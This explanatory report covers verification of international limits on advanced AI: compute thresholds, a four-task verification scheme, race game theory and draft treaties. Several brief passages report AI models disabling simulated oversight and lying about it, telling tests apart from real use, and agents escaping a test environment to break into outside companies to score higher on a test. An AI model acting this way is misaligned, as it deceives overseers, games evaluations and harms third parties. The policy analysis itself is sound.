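# Verification and other technical measures proposed to prevent catastrophic risk from advanced AI

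## What does it mean to verify limits on AI?

Verifying a limit on AI means gathering evidence about whether a company or government is keeping an agreed rule on how it builds or uses powerful AI systems. Researchers and policy groups have proposed many such rules, from compulsory safety tests to a halt on the largest projects. Fewer have studied how rival countries could check one another's compliance without relying on goodwill, and their work borrows much of its vocabulary from nuclear arms control. Most of the checking methods are still designs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the great majority of the approaches they surveyed would need years of research and development before use.

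### The harms the limits aim at

The proposals address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale. Most of the concern is about people using AI to help carry out cyberattacks and biological attacks, and about AI systems escaping human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of expert opinion on these risks. It draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and on evidence published before December 2025.

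The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, because defenders can use the same tools to find and patch flaws first.

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. But someone who knows a protocol may still be unable to carry it out. In early trials, people using AI did little or no better than people using only the internet. A later trial found that AI helped substantially, but only tested this on stand-in tasks. Weapons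 treaties and national security laws make it hard to run an experiment that would settle whether AI helps people make these weapons. Experts also still disagree about how much of an obstacle the equipment and materials are.

Loss of control is the most disputed of these harms. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to act against human intentions, and how much access people will give them. On the evidence of 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause loss of control, though in laboratory experiments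 models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. That judgement is now a year old, and in July 2026 Bengio, as co-chair of a UN scientific panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, in a statement that the UN (2026) released with the panel's preliminary report.

### Chips, compute and models

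An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need, and compute is the computing power such chips supply. Compute is usually counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and reaches 40% of it in practice. Then 10,000 such chips running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand chips would reach the same total in 1,000 days. Both jobs would count equally towards a limit on total FLOP, but a limit on hardware speed could prohibit the first and allow the second.

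Training produces a model. Chips run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through a network of simple units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. The longest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

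Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but popular services produce answers for around a billion people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and divided their use about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. A verifier who finds a huge cluster of chips therefore cannot assume that it is being used for training.

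Developers house these clusters in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. The largest one operating in November 2026, in New Carlisle, has about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

### Why most proposals regulate compute

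A government that wanted to control AI could in principle target the data, the algorithms, the people or the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the standard case for choosing hardware. It notes that developers have generally made models more capable by training them with more compute, so control over large amounts of compute gives some control over the most capable models. It also points to features of compute that data, algorithms and people lack.

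Large clusters are visible because they fill buildings, draw about as much power as a town and need permits. Chips are physical goods, so an owner can stop others from using them, and two users cannot run different jobs on the same capacity at the same time. Compute is also easy to count. The calculation above needs only the number of chips, their speed and the time, so an inspector can calculate an upper bound on the size of a training run without reading the developer's code. Code and data are harder to control because anyone can copy a paper or dataset at almost no cost once it is public, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

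The last part of the argument is that the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to print them, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Ownership is fairly concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

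The weakness of compute limits is that compute is only a proxy for danger. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some narrow models, in biology for instance, may be dangerous although they need little compute, and that better algorithms keep lowering the amount a given ability requires. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, also spreads abilities to people who could never have afforded the original training run. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less effective over time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says it is probably impossible to keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. Instead of permanent prevention, it gives verification the more modest and believable aim of overseeing the newest capabilities for long enough that people can understand them and prepare defences before they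 spread.

### Rule, check and response

Discussions of AI agreements often confuse the rule, the process of checking compliance, and the response to violations, though each can fail separately.

A limit on AI can be verified only if it is a rule that a person can measure. A policy goal such as "do not build dangerous models" has to be translated into a rule such as "do not release a model that scores above this level on this test", and the translation may be poor. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which means that a test can miss a dangerous ability. Even a flawless inspection would then confirm that a developer had followed a rule that did not protect anyone. Most of the verification literature, including the work of Baker and colleagues, sets this difficulty aside and covers only how to check whatever rule the parties agree on. This is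 reasonable because checking any rule, whether on safety testing, military use or sharing access to models, begins with finding out which models, data and code a developer used.

Verification produces a finding about compliance, and enforcement is the response to that finding. In nuclear non-proliferation, different bodies do each job. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and reports, and the UN Security Council decides what to do about an apparent violation. For AI, possible responses range from sanctions and export controls to cyberattacks or military force. Some proposed devices would do both jobs. A chip that blocks forbidden work, for example, both checks compliance and enforces the rule. Whoever holds the keys to such chips has considerable power over their owners, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that power.

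The verifier checks whether the prover is complying with the limits, two terms that come from computer security. The prover may be a company under national law or, in a treaty, a state that answers for the companies on its territory. The prover first declares which large clusters it owns and what it used them for. The verifier then checks whether the declaration is true and complete, and whether the activity it describes is allowed.

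### The four tasks of a verifier

Baker and colleagues, most at the research institute RAND, adapted an International Atomic Energy Agency framework to divide verification into four tasks. They limit it to large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

A hypothetical company, Tarn, illustrates how the tasks differ. It owns one known data centre with 20,000 AI chips. The agreement's only rule is that no developer may release a model trained with large-scale compute until the model has scored below an agreed limit on a test of how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Tarn declares that over 150 days it trained one new model and otherwise ran an older model for its customers.

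- **1A: declared uses are reported truthfully.** Tarn could train the new model on a large body of virology data, leave that data out of its declaration, and hand over the weights of a weaker model for testing. Every later test would then examine the wrong object. The verifier has to establish that the declared data and code produced the declared weights, and that the answers customers receive come from those weights.
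- **1B: the declared models, data and code meet the rules.** Tarn might be truthful about everything and still be in breach, because the new model fails the test or because Tarn released it untested and hoped that nobody would notice. Here the verifier runs the test on a model whose identity is already established.
- **2A: known data centres have no undeclared uses.** Over 150 days, 20,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours. If the declared work adds up to 58 million, the missing 14 million would keep 5,000 chips busy for nearly four months, perhaps long enough to train another model in secret. A careful cheat would leave no gap and would simply claim that serving customers took 14 million more chip-hours than it did. So the verifier also needs an independent estimate of how much compute the declared work should take.
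- **2B: no large undeclared clusters exist.** Tarn could train the secret model in a warehouse that the verifier has never heard of, or on chips scattered over many sites, which Baker and colleagues count as one cluster if a single owner controls them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A hidden cluster of 5,000 would be about one chip in 4,000.

The division covers every logical possibility. If Tarn declared a large use of compute, either the declaration is false, or it is true and the use either breaks the rule or complies with it. If Tarn did not declare it, the work took place in a data centre that the verifier either knows about or does not. The later paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) adopts the scheme. It proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre,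 and presents those records as raw evidence for tasks 1A and 1B.

The division also shows which task a cheat would try to defeat. Suppose a verifier would catch a false declaration, a failed test or a misused data centre nine times in ten, but a hidden cluster only two times in ten. A cheat who knew these odds would build the hidden cluster, and the system would catch it only two times in ten. Spending more on the other three tasks would not help. A cheat might also split the violation evenly between a known data centre and a hidden one so that neither part looks large. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each task at half the overall threshold. They also propose six largely independent layers of verification, each covering all four tasks.

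The scheme does not cover small-scale use. Because it applies only to thousands of chips, inspectors can leave universities, small firms and home computers alone, which is one of its attractions. But Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips. If somebody stole the weights of Tarn's model, a small group could use them while staying far below the threshold. This is a serious gap for biological weapons, with which a handful of people might do great damage. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the gap and think only some of their methods might help close it.

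### The confidentiality problem

To carry out these tasks, a verifier would want to see the weights, the training data, the training code and a sample of what users typed. Developers guard these most closely, and under a treaty the verifier may work for a rival state. Leaked weights would harm the developer commercially and give a rival the capability that the agreement was meant to control.

The location and size of a data centre are of limited use to a competitor, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declarations of what the chips were doing are far more sensitive, because they contain the product itself.

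The verifier also has to keep its test secret. If Tarn saw the questions in the biological weapons test, it could train its model to pass while leaving the dangerous ability in place. The test therefore has to be run on the model somewhere neither side can look inside. Engineers have two main ideas for how to do this. Confidential Computing is a hardware protection that lets an agreed program use secret data without revealing it to anyone. A trusted cluster is a small group of computers, secured by both sides, that can take in a lot of information but release very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". Neither is ready for use between hostile states. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

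Scher and Thiergart also observe that physical access, such as inspectors inside the data centre, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors would see more than the technology would reveal, so a country that wanted a verified agreement soon would have to risk exposing more of its secrets to foreigners than one that could wait for the technology to be developed.

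## Why would countries want proof before limiting their own AI?

The case for verification rests on three claims. A catastrophe caused by AI would harm careful countries as well as the one that caused it. A country that holds back its AI loses trade and military strength if its rivals carry on. And no country can easily see from outside whether a rival is holding back, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. A government that limits its AI without proof that its rivals are doing the same may therefore fall behind and suffer the catastrophe anyway. Baker and colleagues give the example of carelessly developed AI systems that make it easier for terrorists to get weapons of mass destruction. A country that develops its own systems carefully while others do not still faces those terrorists, and has a weaker AI industry.

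Politicians already reason this way. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that senior US legislators of both parties had opposed AI safety proposals, some for fear of losing ground to China. China's government had also retreated from stricter rules, amid arguments there that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security.

### Why both countries may race

The economist Li Gan (2026) uses illustrative numbers to show the problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Each of two countries values its survival at 1 and sole control of the most advanced AI at a further 4. If both pause or both race, they share control equally, which is worth 2 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that races alone gets 0.8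 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Each cell below gives country A's payoff and then country B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not help, because it does not change the payoffs.

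In a prisoner's dilemma, proof alone would not help either, because country A would still race even if it knew for certain that country B had paused. Verification works only when a country expects to suffer for cheating.

But the game changes if a single racer brings a 35% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%. Racing alone is then worth 0.65 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.45, slightly less than pausing together. Each country now wants to pause if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other is racing. In this "trust game", proof that the rival has paused is enough to persuade a country to pause too.

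Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when each kind of game applies to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful thinking. They assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built. In one case, two countries are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about what winning requires. By their formulas, a country in this position will pause alongside a paused rival if catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if catastrophe would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, a country needs only proof that its rival has paused. Below 1.6 it also needs a penalty for cheating, and above 8.9 it needs neither.

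### How likely must detection be?

Suppose a country is keeping an agreement and considers a secret project. If nobody finds the project, the country gains G compared with complying. If somebody does, it ends up L worse off than if it had complied. With a chance of detection p, its expected gain is (1 − p)G and its expected loss is pL. The loss is larger when

p > G / (G + L).

If a country would lose three times as much by being caught cheating (L) as it would gain by cheating undetected (G), any chance of detection above 25% is enough to deter it, provided it weighs only these two things. In Gan's table, G is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. A country that is caught goes back to an open race, so L is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 and the threshold is about 32%. Inspections could therefore miss most violations and still deter them. But the threshold rises as the gain grows relative to the loss. If a government thinks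 winning the race would be worth ten times what it would lose by being caught, the chance of detection has to exceed about 91%.

Deterring a violation is also different from stopping one. Gan points out that at the 32% threshold, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. A government that miscalculates or cares little about the penalty would probably get away with cheating.

The formula also treats detection as a single event, but its timing matters. Discovering a violation after the cheater has overtaken everyone is hardly better than never discovering it. Gan models a follower six months behind a leader, with both pausing while their stocks of chips keep growing. A secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started after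 two years. Inspectors therefore have to find cheating sooner as the pause goes on, which costs more. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant country 10% of the time and L is three times G, the threshold rises from 25% to 32.5%. Gan assumes every finding is true. Gan also includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the exposure of secrets, which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason arms control is rare.

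L depends on how willing the other country is to respond. In Gan's model, the victim of cheating restarts its own programme because waiting would leave it worse off, but a real government might hesitate to resume a race that it thinks could end in disaster. Roussel and colleagues add that countries are not single decision-makers. A US president facing an election every four years may choose a policy that is bad for the country in the long run.

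### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a version of this argument to the US government. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees warn that automating AI research could speed up progress so much that people can't understand or control the results. They add that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

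The signers ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now, or say how fast development should go or what should trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

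*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

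This is strong evidence of what senior people at these companies think, but weaker evidence of what other employees think. The early signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to figures the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticized rival labs' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his chief scientist signed.

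Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". They can stop for a while, and Altman said that the escape had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. But a company that stops for long is in the same position as the country in the table that pauses while its rival races. An agreement among competitors to slow down together may break antitrust law, as one OpenAI signer noted. State lawmakers behind three US AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate anyway, in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

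Other critics suspect that large companies want rules that would keep out competitors, though nobody has shown that this was the motive. Limits that apply only to users of thousands of chips would exempt small firms but still restrict a newcomer trying to catch up.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Verification is meant to address this concern. In an example from Amodo's Substack essay *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, each side might have to prove that certain chips are running finished models and not training new ones. The tools for proving such things take years to build, so Harack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in them now affects which agreements will be politically possible later.

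### Could one country act alone?

Some precautions are worth taking whatever anyone else does. Mowshowitz thinks that AI companies invest far too little in safety research and would sell more if they did more of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues similarly that safety rules would affect the race between countries so little that it is unclear whether they would hurt or help. If so, a government has no reason to wait for proof about its rivals before it requires safety tests or better protection of model weights, though it does have reason to want proof before a long halt.

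The country in the lead might even be able to halt its own AI development. mtslive's newsletter essay *America First* argues that slowing American models might slow Chinese ones without any treaty, because Chinese developers seem to learn a good deal from American models. The essay calls this speculation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* cites the same effect as one reason to start with domestic rules and seek international ones later.

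In Gan's model, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader halts, that contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. If the leader pauses alone for a year, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause. After 12 months, however, the follower overtakes the leader. The 81% follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurement, and the risk figures assume that danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its programme. Without that assumption, the risk with a two-year joint pause is 79% instead of 7%. A leader may therefore have about a year in which it can act without proof, if the follower depends on its ideas that much.

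### Would the leading country want an agreement?

A country that expects to win may prefer its lead to any agreement. The Trump administration has argued that international AI governance would hold the United States back against China, although it has since held talks with China. In Gan's example, a country certain to win the race would get 2.2 by racing (0.6 × 5 − 0.8), less than the 2.5 from pausing together. But if it put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 30% instead of 40%, racing would be worth 2.7 and it would refuse to pause. An agreement that gave it 56% of control instead of half would make pausing the better choice again. A confident leader should therefore be expected to bargain hard over terms, and a small difference in how the two sides judge the risk can decide whether any agreement is acceptable to both.

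The country that is behind in AI may be harder to persuade. In Roussel and colleagues' model, suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both countries behave alike, and catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win safely anyway. The follower races even if the leader pauses, because racing is its best chance of catching up. An agreement between unequal countries would have to include close monitoring of the weaker one, and probably offer it something as well.

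### Is the danger overstated?

Some critics reject the first claim in the argument, that there is a shared catastrophe to prevent. One is Milton Mueller, who wrote a 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* titled *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. According to Malone's summary of the article, Mueller favors specific rules made by people who know each field, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling AI copyright.

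*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes AGI as neither clearly defined nor technically feasible, and attributes the money and political attention it attracts to inflated promises.

The doubt about feasibility that Belsunces Gonçalves raised in August 2025 has become much less convincing. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. The complaint about definitions still matters, because inspectors cannot check a ban on something that nobody can define. Rules for each field would also do little about a general model that can help with both cyberattacks and virology. AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks could cross borders even without AGI or a threat of extinction, so the case for verification does not depend on either.

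Estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are rest on judgement, because nothing like them has ever happened. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on the largest scale. The July escape shows that developers can lose control of AI agents for a time, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could lose it permanently.

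The disagreement matters even to governments convinced of the danger, because they would have to make agreements with governments that are not. If a country in Gan's example believes the chance of catastrophe is zero, it values pausing together at 2.8, an open race at 2.2 and racing alone at 4.2. It still gains from an agreement, because it saves the cost of racing, but the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating rises from 32% to 70%. Even 70% is probably too low, because the example ignores the economic benefits that a pause would delay, which a sceptical government would care about most.

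## Which international agreements have been proposed, and what have governments accepted?

Scientists from China and the West have been trying since 2023 to draft limits on AI that both sides could accept. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford that October. Four more have followed, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The participants do not represent their governments but have access to them. After the second meeting, in Beijing, they presented their text to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's own account, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

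### The scientists' red lines

The Beijing meeting of March 2024 produced a list of red lines, meaning things that an agreement would forbid outright. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
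- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines

An inspector could not yet use this list, because it does not put numbers on "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". The lines also mix abilities with behaviour. Before a model is released, testers can check whether it is able to copy itself, but they can detect power-seeking only when a system does it. OpenAI's escaped agents may have crossed the line on cyberattacks in July 2026, depending on whether the line is judged by what such agents can do or by how much their victims lost.

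The signers knew that the lines needed more work, and asked for ways to test systems against them before any system came close to crossing one. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and countries whose rules failed an international audit to lose access to global markets. They also wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

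IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which the scientists agreed in Venice that September, proposes three ways to prepare for risks from advanced AI. National safety authorities would make emergency preparedness agreements covering how to register models, report incidents and plan for disasters. A safety assurance framework would require developers to make a convincing case that a powerful model is safe before they deploy it. Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research into verification, through funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. The signers wanted this research done across many countries so that no single government would control the tools that others had to trust.

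The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 combined the two approaches. Its signers called for safety assurance from developers, red lines for AI behaviour that other countries could verify, research on systems that are safe by design, and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). (Concordia AI's chief executive was a signer.) They also warned that some existing systems showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, whereas earlier statements had treated the worst risks as mostly in the future.

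By April 2026, when the Dialogue met in London, the signers expected people or groups with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. In the full text (Tsinghua University, 2026), they ask governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They want "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" and say that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

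The London text also shows how little the Beijing list had achieved. It says that some AI systems can now carry out cyberattacks that used to take specialists weeks, and that the best systems outperform PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. On a plain reading, the line on cyberattacks has probably been crossed, and the line on weapons may have been. No institution was responsible for detecting this or responding to it.

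The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate appeal issued in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, they have not reached one.

### Four plans with a compute limit

Other authors avoid the problem of defining dangerous behaviour by limiting compute instead. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four:

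- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a complete draft treaty.
- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that combines modified chips, tracking of hardware and legal controls.
- *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both aim to prevent superintelligence and both set their ban far higher.

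The table gives the thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. The chip numbers in brackets are approximate numbers of H100s. Post-training means training a finished model further.

| Plan | Training banned above | Hardware banned above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | No limit | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No limit | No threshold |
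| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 chips) | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 chips) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 chips) | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 chips) |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of the ceilings that regulatory proposals often cite, and they say that crossing such a ceiling triggers "higher scrutiny". But Koopmanschap, who helped write both papers, lists it as a ban.

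The plans would affect Tarn, the hypothetical company with 20,000 AI chips, very differently. If each chip achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed, Tarn's cluster reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours, 10²⁵ in two weeks and 10²⁷ in four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore end Tarn's work on new large models almost entirely. *Keep the Future Human* would let Tarn train for years under licence or monitoring. *A Narrow Path* has the same limit on total training, but Tarn's cluster is twice as fast as the plan's hardware limit allows. The largest permitted cluster would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so in practice the hardware limit is stricter than the training limit.

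A hardware limit also helps if a country abandons an agreement. That country can then ignore any limit it accepted on total FLOP, but it can train only as fast as its chips allow, so smaller clusters give other countries more time to notice and respond.

The plans also differ in what they allow below their bans. Scher and colleagues would not regulate training below 10²² FLOP and would require approval from there up to 10²⁴ FLOP, where their ban begins. The two plans with a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP require no licence or monitoring below 10²⁵ FLOP unless the cluster is fast enough to need it. Under these two plans, a developer could therefore legally train, without telling anyone, a model that Scher and colleagues would prohibit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would stop only the runs above their threshold and have no intermediate category.

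### Why the limits are so far apart

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, so each threshold is partly a judgement about how much risk to accept. Scher and colleagues deliberately set theirs below the compute used to train strong models that already existed, such as DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which each took between 3 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for limits below what countries already have. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would allow runs with at least 200 times the compute used for any of those three models.

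A lower limit also leaves more margin for improvements in algorithms, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this compute falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model that matches one needing 10²⁷ FLOP today.

Under an earlier plan, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute limit, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limit when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. Scher and colleagues go furthest and would ban research that makes training more efficient.

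Some evidence suggests that a limit on compute would not be enough without such a ban. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past improvements in algorithms and estimates what fraction researchers could have developed under various limits. It concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow this progress dramatically. The estimates are based only on how much compute researchers actually used. Under a limit, they might have found ways to use less, so the limit could have slowed them even less than estimated.

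### The strictest plan in detail

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Their proposed treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. They offer the treaty as an example of what governments could sign, and admit that the political will does not yet exist.

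**Who joins.** The United States and China would lead the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Other countries would join as ordinary members, and the Council could later give some of them seats. The main incentive to join is access to AI chips, which members would generally not sell to countries outside the agreement. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could accept inspections without being a formal member, as it already does for its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

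**What is banned.** The treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Tarn's cluster would reach the post-training limit in three and a half hours. That limit also covers models that existed before the treaty. Many of these have public weights, so nobody can stop people from running them, but governments might stop large modifications. The treaty would also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many sites, and faster AI chips. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal, and the treaty's technical body could exempt safe projects from the compute limits.

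Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be monitored and would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Even under favourable conditions, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the threshold for the ban, so a hobbyist could not easily cross it by accident. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

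**Who inspects.** A developer would have to give the technical body access to all the code and data before starting a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, and could not take data away. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The United States and China would also each use their intelligence agencies to run their own verification, and would receive everything the technical body learned.

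This would give each country considerable power over the other's industry. A Chinese inspector could delay a harmless American project, or an American inspector a Chinese one, and the draft does not limit the reasons for refusing approval. The draft also allows less physical inspection of sensitive sites such as military data centres, where verification would rely more on technical monitoring. Scher and colleagues think this exception would make the treaty easier to accept, but acknowledge that other members might find it unfair.

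A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

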